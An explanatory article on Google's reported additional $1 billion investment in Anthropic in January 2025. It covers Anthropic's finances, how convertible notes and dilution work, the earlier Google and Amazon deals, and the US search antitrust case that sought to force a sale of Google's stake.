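# Google's additional $1 billion investment in Anthropic

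## The two companies and how an investment of this kind works

On 22 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google was investing more than $1 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models. Google had already invested about $2 billion in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly invests $1B+ in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025).

### Anthropic at the start of 2025

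Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 and sought to set it apart from rivals by focusing on AI safety, according to *Google invests further $1bn in OpenAI rival Anthropic*, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times. Anthropic sells Claude, a series of large language models, mainly to businesses. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and then write prose or computer code on request. Many businesses connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API) and pay according to how much text they send and receive.

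Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware and some other US states offer. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and against a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The board may therefore lawfully give up some of its investors' profit for other ends. A body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the directors.

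Anthropic was not making a profit in January 2025. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in December 2024 (about $83 million for the month, multiplied by twelve), roughly ten times the level of a year before, a person with knowledge of its finances told the Financial Times. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites Reuters' account of a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, twelve times the 2024 figure. Earlier months had brought in far less than December, and revenue for the whole of 2024 was therefore a little under $0.4 billion. The operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, which implies about $2.4 billion in 2024, or about six times that year's revenue.

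A loss on this scale arises because an AI developer spends money on a model before earning any from it. Training, the long computation that produces a model, comes before the first sale, and work on the next, more expensive model starts while customers are still paying for the current one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities. The study also quotes a cloud company's view that the quality of AI results depended mostly on how much computing went into training. If that is right, a developer that waits until its own sales can pay for training will have a worse model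 than its rivals, and soon fewer customers.

Ordinary bank loans suit such a business badly because banks look for steady income or property they can seize, and Anthropic had heavy losses and rented most of its computing. It could instead sell investors a stake in the company. The Financial Times reported that investors did not expect Anthropic or its rivals to make a profit soon, but believed the technology could eventually create trillions of dollars in value. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had each raised more than $10 billion in 2024. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

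### Google as investor, supplier and competitor

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, owned part of Anthropic, rented computers to it and sold competing AI models. An investor that also supplies, buys from or competes with the company it funds is called a strategic investor. Amazon, which also runs a large cloud business and develops its own models, was another strategic investor in Anthropic and had announced $8 billion of investments in it over the preceding 18 months.

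Google held non-voting stock, which carries a claim on a company's value but no vote on its affairs. Data Center Dynamics reported, citing court documents obtained by The New York Times, that Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Anthropic's stock is now publicly traded, and its strategic partners still hold mainly non-voting shares. A shareholder without votes can still have influence in other ways. The FTC staff examined three partnerships (Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic) and found that at least one gave the cloud company's executives an opportunity to consult with or advise the developer. The published version of the findings does not identify which, so it is unclear whether Google had this opportunity.

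As a supplier, Google rents out computing power from its data centres through its cloud division, including access to tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it designs for training and running AI models. At the time, developers could use TPUs only by renting them through Google's cloud, because Google did not sell the chips. When Google's relationship with Anthropic became public in February 2023, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, spoke of providing infrastructure for "the next generation of AI start-ups" and gave Anthropic as his example (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Business customers can also pay for models from several developers through Google's cloud. By 2026 nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Nolan.

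Claude competed with Gemini, Google's own family of models. Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, grew out of a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for reportedly more than $500 million. Google researchers had invented the technology underlying both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, but the company had been slower than others to turn it into products. The Financial Times described the Anthropic investment as part of an effort to diversify Google's AI business.

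These interests sometimes conflict. When a business picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a sale as a developer of models but gains a little as a shareholder. If the business uses Claude through Google's cloud, Google also earns money from the cloud service. Anthropic's spending on Google's computers is income for Google whether or not Anthropic ever makes a profit.

### Why cloud companies provide the money

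Part of the explanation is that a further $1 billion was a large sum for Anthropic but a modest one for Google. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2024 alone was $13 billion, most of it for servers and data centres, which is more than thirty times Anthropic's revenue for the whole year.

Anthropic could also raise money from venture capital firms. One of them, Lightspeed Venture Partners, was leading a separate $2 billion investment that same month, at a valuation of about $60 billion. Most of the cash that a venture firm puts into an AI developer goes to another company's data centres, whereas a cloud company that invests can get much of its money back. In what the FTC staff called "circular spending", the cloud company invests, the developer commits to buy cloud services from it, and the cash returns as revenue while the investor keeps its shares. To that extent, the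 investor is really contributing the use of its machines, and its cost is the cost of providing them. Using press reports, the staff put Google's investment in Anthropic up to then at $2.55 billion, including a separate $550 million from early 2023, and Anthropic's spending commitment to Google's cloud at no less than $3 billion. On those figures, Anthropic had promised Google more than it had received, though in exchange for computing that it needed anyway.

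A cloud company also takes less risk than a venture firm, which is left holding only shares if a start-up fails. One cloud company, whose name the staff withheld, reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the same equipment to other customers or use it itself.

Cloud companies have disputed that the investment and the cloud contract form a single bargain, and at least one said publicly that separate teams had decided on the two. But FTC staff who read the companies' internal documents found that several companies appeared to treat the two as linked, and that one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Documents that executives wrote for one another are better evidence of motive than public statements, but the names were removed, so they cannot show what Google in particular was thinking. Circular spending also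 uses chips that the cloud company could otherwise rent to other customers. AI chips were scarce in these years, and some developers reportedly waited months for them.

### How the money becomes a stake

When investors buy new shares in a private company, the price per share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, is the company's post-money valuation. The new investors' percentage stake is their investment divided by this valuation. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion "including the investment" (Fortune, 2026). The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company, which was valued at $900 billion before their investment. These valuations don't mean that anyone has offered to buy the whole company for that amount.

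The shares in such rounds are usually preferred stock, which is paid before ordinary shares if the company is sold or wound up. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 2% of a company, and a buyer later takes over the whole company for only $10 billion. With ordinary shares the investor would receive $200 million, but the usual kind of preferred stock entitles the investor to the original $1 billion first. If the company sold for more than $50 billion, 2% of the proceeds would be worth more than $1 billion, and the investor would normally exchange the preferred shares for ordinary ones.

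A convertible note is a loan that later turns into shares, usually preferred stock. The contract sets a formula for the share price, so the two sides don't have to agree on a price when the loan is made. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explain that very young companies are hard to value, so they often use such notes. Holloway's *Convertible Debt*, a guide to this kind of funding, puts the usual round at several hundred thousand dollars. Anthropic, whose value may triple within a year, is also hard to price, but the sum planned for it was much larger. Court documents described by Data Center Dynamics included a plan for Google to invest a further $750 million through convertible debt in September 2025.

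The formula commonly gives the lender a discount on the price investors pay in the next round, as a reward for investing early. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, which are not the terms of any investment by Google.

For example, an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note with a 20% discount and, for simplicity, no interest. Some months later the company raises $4 billion from other investors at a post-money valuation of $50 billion. After the round there are 1,000 million shares, so each costs the new investors $50. The lender pays 20% less, or $40, so the $1 billion loan becomes 25 million shares, or 2.5% of the company. At the full price it would have become 20 million shares, or 2%. The lender's shares are worth $1.25 billion at the new price, and the extra $250 million comes at the expense of the other shareholders, who own smaller percentages than they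 would have without the discount. Until the loan converts, the lender owns none of the company, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to say how much of a private company an investor owns.

Many notes also have a valuation cap, which is the highest company value the formula may use. With a cap of $30 billion and the same number of shares, the lender in the example would pay about $30 a share and get about 3.3% of the company. The further the company's value rises above the cap, the more the cap is worth to the lender. The company records that increase as a loss because the shares it owes have become more valuable. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and Nolan traced $72.4 billion of it to the increased value of its convertible notes, which was not a cash expense. A 20% discount adds only 25% to the value of a loan, so a charge of this size suggests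 that at least some of Anthropic's notes had a capped or fixed conversion price.

After conversion, the lender is an ordinary investor, whose percentage of the company falls when the company issues new shares. This is called dilution. If the company in the example without a cap next raises $20 billion at a post-money valuation of $100 billion, it issues 250 million new shares at $80 each.

| | Lender's shares | All shares | Price per share | Lender's percentage | Value of the stake |
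|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the note converts | 25 million | 1,000 million | $50 | 2.5% | $1.25 billion |
| After the further round | 25 million | 1,250 million | $80 | 2.0% | $2 billion |

The lender has sold no shares, but its percentage ownership has fallen by a fifth, while the value of its stake has risen by $750 million. To stay at 2.5%, it would have had to buy another 6.25 million shares in the second round for $500 million. An investor in a company that raises money as often as Anthropic did must keep buying shares to keep the same percentage.

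## The January 2025 investment

The Financial Times first reported the new investment on 22 January 2025, citing four unnamed people with knowledge of the situation. Bloomberg and CNBC followed, each citing one anonymous source. Bloomberg's *Google Invests Another $1 Billion in AI Developer Anthropic* (2025) put the new money at $1 billion, while CNBC reported "more than $1 billion" and added that Google already owned 10% of Anthropic.

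| Outlet | Anonymous sources | New money | Google's earlier investment | Response from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Four | More than $1 billion | About $2 billion committed | Both declined to comment |
| Bloomberg | One | $1 billion | More than $2 billion invested | Anthropic declined to comment; Google did not immediately respond |
| CNBC | One | More than $1 billion | $2 billion invested; 10% stake | None reported |

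In 2023 Google committed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic over time, so it had not necessarily paid the whole sum by January 2025.

The three reports may also be less independent than they look. CNBC's source gave the same figures for Anthropic's revenue growth as the Financial Times's source had, and may have been the same person. Anthropic was trying to raise money from other investors that month, and news of fast-growing sales and more money from Google would have helped. The revenue figure was sound, though, because when Anthropic (2025) announced a later funding round, it put its run-rate (annualised) revenue at approximately $1 billion at the beginning of 2025.

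Better evidence for the investment came in March 2025, from documents that Anthropic had filed in the US government's antitrust case against Google over online search. A company has much stronger reasons to be accurate in a court filing than an anonymous source has when talking to a reporter. Anthropic's law firm sent an unredacted copy of the documents to The New York Times, whose *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) reported that Google had by then invested more than $3 billion in total. That fits an earlier $2 billion or so plus a further $1 billion.

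The Financial Times reported the investment in January 2025, but some later summaries wrongly date it to March. SiliconANGLE published its account of the Financial Times report on 22 January. The original article, as The Irish Times carried it, quotes an interview that Dario Amodei gave to CNBC "on Tuesday", which CNBC dates to 21 January. The mistake may come from two related events in March, when Anthropic closed a funding round and The New York Times published the figures from the court documents. The date the companies signed their agreement is unknown. CNBC wrote that Google "has agreed" to invest, so the companies had presumably settled terms by 22 January, but none of the three outlets reported when Google would pay.

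The $1 billion equalled about four months of Anthropic's 2024 operating loss. Amodei said that week that Anthropic limited customers' use of its API partly because its infrastructure was struggling to keep up with demand, and SiliconANGLE suggested that Google's money could make it easier to buy more hardware. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI, a rival, was working with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank on a $100 billion data centre project called Stargate.

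### The March 2025 round as a guide to the price

None of the January reports gave the price at which Google was investing. The nearest guide is the funding round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, which the same outlets were covering that month. It was a different transaction. The Financial Times called it "a separate deal", and Fitzmaurice, in *Google will invest a further $1 billion in AI startup Anthropic*, also wrote that Google's investment was not part of it. (The article opens by saying that Google had "announced" its plans, but its source was the Financial Times, and both companies declined to clarify the matter.)

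By the time the round closed in March, it had grown from $2 billion to $3.5 billion, at a post-money valuation of $61.5 billion, roughly three times Anthropic's previous valuation. The new investors received about 5.7% of the company. The valuation was around 60 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which made sense only if revenue kept growing very quickly. Annualised revenue had passed $5 billion by August 2025.

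At a valuation of $61.5 billion, $1 billion buys about 1.6% of the company. This is a reasonable benchmark because outside investors negotiated the price within weeks of Google's investment, but Google may have paid a different price. If it invested through a convertible note, its percentage would depend on the formula in the contract and on which later round triggered the conversion. The table shows how much the percentage could vary, using a hypothetical discount and a hypothetical cap close to Anthropic's valuation before the Lightspeed round.

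| Assumed terms for $1 billion | Calculation | Google's percentage after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at the March 2025 price | $1 billion ÷ $61.5 billion | 1.6% |
| Note converting in March 2025 at a 20% discount | $1.25 billion ÷ $61.5 billion | 2.0% |
| Note converting in March 2025 with a $20 billion cap | $1 billion ÷ $20 billion | 5.0% |
| Note converting in September 2025 without a discount or cap | $1 billion ÷ $183 billion | 0.5% |

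The last row uses the valuation from Anthropic's next funding round. The highest result is about nine times the lowest, even though Google pays the same amount in each case.

Google's reported stakes before and after the investment do not narrow the range much. CNBC reported a 10% stake in January, and the court documents showed 14% in March. If the new $1 billion accounted for the whole increase, it bought 4% of Anthropic, which implies a valuation of about $25 billion, far below the valuation at which Lightspeed invested. But CNBC did not give a source or date for the 10%, and the two figures may differ in how they count unconverted notes. Earlier notes could also have converted to shares between the two dates, raising Google's percentage without any new money.

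### What the companies did not disclose

The reports did not include the price, the type of investment, or any terms for converting it into shares. They also left unclear whether the investment was a new decision or a payment Google had promised earlier.

Google had used both shares and notes before. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a series of purchases of non-voting shares and a series of convertible notes that could convert only into non-voting shares. The published version omits the amounts at the companies' request. The CMA made its decision on 19 November 2024, two months before the new investment became public, so the document is evidence only of the companies' usual practice. That practice makes it likely that the new investment also came without voting rights, which is consistent with the court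 documents.

Alphabet's accounts set an upper limit on the earlier notes. Alphabet held $921 million of convertible notes at the end of 2023 and $2.9 billion a year later. These totals cover every company it had lent to in this way, and the accompanying explanation does not name any of them. The increase of about $2 billion would fit large loans to Anthropic, but it could include loans to others. The balance at the end of 2024 would not include money that Google paid in January 2025.

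A later balance would not show the price either if Alphabet kept the same accounting method. Alphabet records most of its notes at amortised cost, which is roughly the amount it lent, adjusted for items such as fees and expected losses. This figure does not rise when the borrower becomes more valuable, so a $1 billion note with a very generous cap would be recorded at about the same amount as one with no cap. Amazon has published more about its investment. In an April 2026 filing, it valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion and its non-voting preferred stock at $32 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

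Webull's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Annual Report (Form 10-K)*, a summary of Alphabet's 2024 report, mentions an unrealised gain of $8.0 billion in January 2025 on an unnamed private company, after a transaction that provided a new price for the investment. The timing suggests Anthropic, but the gain is too large unless the transaction valued Anthropic well above the March price. Under the terms in the court documents, Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic, and a 15% stake was worth about $9.2 billion at the March valuation. Google had paid more than $3 billion for its holding, so its total profit at that valuation was about $6.2 billion at most.

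It is just as hard to establish whether the January money was new. According to The New York Times, the $750 million loan planned for September 2025 fell under a convertible note that the companies had agreed to in 2023. A reporter who heard about that loan but not the 2023 agreement could easily have described it as a new investment, and the same thing may have happened in January.

The FTC staff's count of $2.55 billion in earlier investment by Google already included the whole 2023 commitment of up to $2 billion. If Google was only paying the rest of that commitment in January, its total investment could not have exceeded $2.55 billion, yet by March it was more than $3 billion. Assuming that the staff's count was otherwise complete, at least $450 million must have come from an agreement that was not publicly known before January. The companies may have reached that agreement in January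 2025, or earlier and kept it private. The Financial Times and CNBC both described the investment as new, which favours January, but their sources may not have known about or mentioned an earlier contract.

Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October 2026, is the most likely place for a direct answer. US securities rules require it to list the securities that the company sold privately in the previous three years, which would include a sale to Google in January 2025. However, the rules allow a company to describe the buyers as a class, such as "accredited investors", instead of naming them. An entry with the right date and amount would not necessarily show that Google was the buyer.

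The two companies' filings are also difficult to compare. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, checked Anthropic's amended prospectus against its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately. Both parties named the relationship in only four cases, and neither of Google's was among them. Even when both parties disclose a relationship, their figures can differ. Amazon and Anthropic reported values $15.7 billion apart for the same notes.

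This evidence supports the conclusion that Google invested roughly $1 billion more in Anthropic around the start of 2025 and that the investment gave Google no voting rights. It does not establish the type of investment, the price, the conversion terms or the date of the original promise.

### Google's reasons

The Financial Times gave two motives for the investment, diversification and competition with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, but did not attribute either to anyone at Google. In March, Google gave The New York Times a more general explanation, saying it had bought stakes in a number of companies to make a return and grow the market.

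Diversification could mean hedging against Gemini falling behind. Chris Nicholson, an investor at Page One Ventures, told The New York Times that Google had enough cash to "bet on multiple horses". Gruber (2026) similarly argued that Google wins if Gemini succeeds and does not lose if Claude does. He added that OpenAI was a complication because its success would not benefit Google in either way.

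The small size of the investment also limits its value as a hedge. Google earned $198 billion from search and related advertising in 2024, so $1 billion was about two days of that revenue. If chatbots took 5% of it, Google would lose about $10 billion a year. For a 1.6% stake to be worth $10 billion, Anthropic would need a valuation of more than $600 billion, ten times the March 2025 figure. Anthropic could reach that valuation if Claude were the product taking the customers. Google's earlier shares and notes already gave it some protection, and the January investment added a small amount.

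Profit is the reason with the most direct support, because Google gave it publicly and because Alphabet regularly invests in private companies. At the end of 2024, Alphabet held shares in such companies that cost $21.2 billion and were recorded at $35.5 billion. The new investment was only about 1% of Alphabet's $95.7 billion in cash and marketable securities, but it was a substantial bet on one company, equal to nearly 5% of the original cost of those shares. Google's stake later became worth many times what it had paid, but this is poor evidence of what its executives expected in January 2025.

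Google may also have wanted to avoid dilution. An investor with 10% of Anthropic would have fallen to about 9.4% after the $3.5 billion round in March. To stay at 10%, it would have had to buy a tenth of the new shares for $350 million. Google invested almost three times that amount, so avoiding dilution can explain only part of the decision, unless Google was also preparing for later rounds.

Competition for Anthropic's cloud spending best explains the timing. In November 2024 Amazon announced that it would invest another $4 billion, and its cloud business became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". Anthropic agreed to train future models on Amazon's Trainium chips, which compete with Google's TPUs. In December Amazon announced plans to build Anthropic a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of these chips and more than five times the computing power used to train Anthropic's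 leading model at the time. Google therefore risked losing much of the business of a large and fast-growing customer. Its cloud revenue had risen by 31% in 2024, to $43.2 billion, and AI developers were among the customers that could keep it growing.

Some of the $1 billion may have returned to Google as payment for cloud services. But none of the first reports mentioned a new commitment by Anthropic to buy those services, and SiliconANGLE wrote that it was unclear whether the investment would lead Anthropic to use more of Google's cloud.

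## The 2023 investments it added to

Google had invested in Anthropic at least three times before January 2025. It took a stake of about 10% around the end of 2022, joined a funding round in May 2023, and committed up to $2 billion more that October. Amazon became Anthropic's other large investor in the same period.

### The first stake and the first cloud agreement

The first purchase became public in early February 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Google was paying $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic (Mollman, 2023). That price implies a valuation of about $3 billion.

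The CMA found that Google and Anthropic signed the first version of a side letter, a supplementary contract on Google's rights, in October 2022. This was before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, although news coverage presented the investment as Google's backing for a challenger to ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) dated the investment itself to the end of 2022.

Press reports disagree about the amount. Bloomberg reported in February 2023 that Google had invested almost $400 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). By October, The Wall Street Journal had put Google's earlier investment at $550 million, the figure FTC staff later used. Part of the increase may come from a $450 million round in May 2023, which the venture firm Spark Capital led and Google joined, according to Coinlive. That round can't explain Bloomberg's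 figure, which came out three months earlier. The May round valued Anthropic at nearly $5 billion, so shares that had cost Google $300 million were worth roughly $450 million after dilution.

On 3 February 2023 the companies also announced a cloud agreement. Anthropic chose Google as its "preferred cloud provider", and Google planned to build large clusters of TPUs and graphics processing units (GPUs, the more common type of AI chip) where Anthropic would train and run its models. The announcement by Google Cloud (2023) gave no price or duration and did not mention the investment. Anthropic had used Google's cloud since 2021.

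It is unclear how closely Google's $300 million investment was tied to Anthropic's cloud agreement. Three people told the Financial Times that Anthropic had to spend the money on Google's cloud, according to a summary by TheFly. The Verge repeated this, then published a correction describing the cloud agreement as a separate deal. The FTC staff's findings suggest that two separate contracts can still form a single bargain. Any such condition may have made little difference, since a company training large models on Google's machines would probably have spent that much there anyway.

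### The commitment of October 2023

On 27 October 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion. *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (Hu, 2023) reported that Google had paid $500 million upfront and would add $1.5 billion over time. The companies did not publish a schedule or any conditions for the later payments.

The money came as a convertible note that would turn into shares at Anthropic's next funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023). At the May 2023 valuation, $500 million would have bought about 10% of Anthropic. At roughly $20 billion, the company's last valuation before March 2025, it would have bought 2.5%. Neither company disclosed whether the note had a discount or a valuation cap.

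Anthropic had also agreed to spend more than $3 billion on Google's cloud over four years, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Data Center Knowledge, which cited a person with knowledge of the matter. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic signed this contract before the new investment, according to Music Business Worldwide. *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives* says Anthropic agreed to use Google's cloud in return for the $2 billion. The order of signing doesn't show whether one deal was in return for the other, because the companies could have negotiated both together.

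The $3 billion over four years averages $750 million a year, a little under a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2024. The contract gave Google a large, predictable customer but left Anthropic free to buy most of its computing elsewhere.

Google Cloud disclosed some of the purchases on 8 November 2023 in *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic*. Anthropic was starting to use Google's newest chip, the TPU v5e, for inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Google said the chip delivered 2.3 times the training performance per dollar of the previous generation. Anthropic also used two Google databases, one for recording transactions and one for analysing large amounts of data, as well as Google's security services. A customer that has built its systems around such products can't switch providers quickly. The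 FTC staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud companies, and noted that software written for one type of AI chip may not work on another.

### Amazon's larger investment

Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic on 25 September 2023, a month before Google's commitment became public. Like Google, it invested through convertible notes, paying $1.25 billion at first with the ability to add $2.75 billion later. Amazon received a minority stake, and Anthropic said its corporate governance would not change.

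Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider" for its most important work, a position that Google had seemed to hold since February. Amazon announced that Anthropic would train and deploy its future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. But Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use the chips "in addition to existing solutions", which left room for Google. About six weeks later, Google announced that Claude was running on its TPU v5e.

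With the further $4 billion that it added in November 2024, Amazon's announced total was more than three times Google's.

| Date | Investor | Amount announced or reported | Cloud arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Google | $300 million (later reports give higher figures) | Google named preferred cloud provider in February 2023 |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | AWS becomes primary cloud provider |
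| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | Anthropic to spend more than $3 billion over four years |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | AWS also becomes primary training partner |

### Why Anthropic wanted two rival backers

A developer with one large backer depends on that company for both money and computing power, and may struggle to replace either if the two fall out or the backer favours its own models. The CMA concluded from internal documents that Anthropic appears to have arranged its supply contracts to avoid relying on one company. With two suppliers, Anthropic could also compare prices and get chips from one when the other had none to spare. When it expanded its use of Google's chips in 2026, Anthropic said it ran Claude on several platforms for better performance and greater resilience.

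Having two backers also helped Anthropic's sales, because businesses often prefer to buy AI models through the cloud company that already holds their data. Amazon offered Claude through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, in 2023, and in March 2024 Anthropic signed an agreement to distribute its models through Google's equivalent, Vertex AI. An exclusive contract with either company would have prevented Anthropic from selling to many of the other's customers.

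Anthropic did not have to accept much less money in exchange. By January 2025, Amazon and Google had announced investments in Anthropic totaling about $10.6 billion, roughly three-quarters of the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had reportedly put into OpenAI. The main drawback was that Anthropic's engineers had to make the same models run well on chips from different designers.

Amazon accepted that Anthropic, which it was funding, would go on paying at least $3 billion to Google, Amazon's competitor. It also agreed to develop future chips with Anthropic, which knew Google's chips well. Anthropic had described its February 2023 agreement with Google as a way for the two companies to "co-develop AI computing systems".

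Google gave up more because it had been Anthropic's preferred supplier before Amazon. It lost that position within eight months, and Anthropic could spend Google's investment on Amazon's machines once it had met its commitment to Google's cloud. Google's contracts to supply computing and to distribute Claude were non-exclusive, so it had no right to prevent this. Google committed $2 billion only a month after Amazon's announcement, which suggests that it was defending its position, although the talks may have begun earlier.

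As a shareholder, however, Google gained from Amazon's investment. The money diluted Google's stake but made Anthropic less likely to fail, and it paid for the models that the value of Google's shares depended on. Amazon benefited from Google's money in the same way.

### FTX and the sale of a large stake

Anthropic's largest early investor was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then run by Sam Bankman-Fried. It invested about $500 million in 2022, more than Google's reported first investment. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its shares in Anthropic passed to administrators whose job was to raise as much money as possible for its creditors.

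The administrators sold the holding in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts it at roughly 8% of Anthropic and the reported price at $884 million. That price probably covered only part of the shares, because for the full 8% it would imply a valuation of about $11 billion, and Anthropic's last valuation before March 2025 was nearly twice that.

A bankruptcy sale like this is a risk for any company with a few large shareholders, because the seller wants the highest price and has no reason to care who buys. Whether the shares carry votes matters a great deal to a company that wants its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit. If FTX's shares had no votes, like Google's, the buyers acquired a claim on Anthropic's value but no say in how it was run. The same would apply if Google sold its non-voting shares, by choice or under a court order.

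### What the 2023 agreements fixed for later years

By the end of 2023, Google had promised Anthropic payments that would continue for years and give Google no voting rights. Anthropic had promised to spend money on cloud services until about 2027.

The 2023 agreements also covered the $750 million loan planned for September 2025. It is unclear whether this loan was the last part of the $2 billion commitment or an addition to it. Google had invested more than $3 billion in total by March 2025, before the loan was due, which allows a rough check.

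| Assumption about the $750 million | Most that Google could have paid by March 2025 under the publicly reported deals | Remainder needed to exceed $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the $2 billion | $550 million + $1.25 billion = $1.8 billion | More than $1.2 billion |
| Separate from the $2 billion | $550 million + $2 billion = $2.55 billion | More than $450 million |

An extra investment of about $1 billion in January 2025 is enough if the loan was separate. If the loan was part of the $2 billion, the January investment must have been larger than $1.2 billion, or Google must have made another, unreported payment. A separate loan is therefore more likely, but not certain, because the Financial Times and CNBC reported the January investment as "more than $1 billion", which could mean more than $1.2 billion.

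The loan's value to each side depended on its conversion price. At Anthropic's September 2025 valuation, $750 million would buy about 0.4% of the company. If the loan capped the conversion valuation at $20 billion, the same amount would buy 3.75%, worth almost $7 billion. With a low cap, Google had locked in a very low price two years in advance. Without one, the agreement mainly benefited Anthropic, which could count on the cash even if other investors lost interest.

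Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic, which restricted what it could gain from converting at a low price. It held 14% in March 2025, when one percentage point of Anthropic was worth about $615 million. Converting $750 million at the March price would have brought Google to the limit, unless sales of new shares to other investors had first diluted its stake. The companies have not disclosed when they agreed on the limit, so it may have been added to the 2023 terms later.

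## The search monopoly case and the threat of a forced sale

When the January 2025 investment became public, the US Department of Justice was asking a federal court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic. The request was part of *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about web search that the department and 11 states had filed in October 2020, before Anthropic existed. The department dropped the request in March 2025. In September the court rejected a milder measure that would have required Google to give notice of new AI investments.

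### How a search case reached AI investments

The case concerned contracts under which Google paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to be the default search engine in most browsers and on most phones. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had used the contracts to maintain monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Rival search engines could not reach enough users to collect the data they needed to improve. The ruling did not concern Google's investments in other companies.

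AI became important at the second stage of the case, when the court had to choose remedies. A US court can forbid the illegal contracts and also try to restore the competition they suppressed, which requires a view of where new competitors might come from. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), no witness at the 2023 trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 described it as an emerging one. By then tens of millions of people were using chatbots, including Claude, to find information they had previously looked for with a search engine.

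The department and the states filed their first detailed proposal on 20 November 2024, a day after the UK competition authority closed its own review of Google's partnership with Anthropic. The proposal would have required Google to sell its AI investments and make no new ones in "any company that controls a search access point or an AI product", according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025). The plaintiffs argued that AI companies might enter the search market, and that Google could entrench its monopoly by investing in them. A company that owns part of a potential rival loses less when the rival takes its customers, so it has less reason to compete for them. It may also gain influence over the rival's plans.

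Google replied that the proposal would discourage its investment in AI and harm American technological leadership. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Google was investing another $1 billion in Anthropic.

The risk to the new money was modest. If Google had bought $1 billion of shares at a fair price and then had to sell them at a 20% discount, it would have lost $200 million, which Alphabet could easily afford. Google may have thought a forced sale unlikely, especially as a new administration had taken office two days before the report. An earlier contract may also have required Google to invest the money.

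### Anthropic's argument against a sale

Anthropic went to court on 14 February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*. It asked to submit written testimony and a friend-of-the-court brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Anthropic argued that a "forced, expedited sale" could depress its market value and make it harder to raise capital, as quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*. Co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to end their relationship, The New York Times reported.

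A forced sale could have hurt Anthropic, even though Google would have borne the direct loss. Buyers offer less when they know the owner must sell by a deadline. Google's 14% stake was worth about $8.6 billion at the March 2025 valuation, more than twice what Anthropic raised in that month's funding round. Investors could have bought Anthropic shares from Google at a discount, and none of that money would have gone to Anthropic. Anthropic might have had to lower the price of its new shares to compete.

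A hypothetical 20% discount would have reduced the valuation from $61.5 billion to $49.2 billion, so Anthropic would have had to sell about 7.1% of the company to raise $3.5 billion, instead of 5.7%. The other shareholders would have noticed the difference, but it would not have threatened the company's survival. The proposed ban on new investments could have cost Anthropic more, since it would presumably have stopped the $750 million loan that Google was due to make in September 2025.

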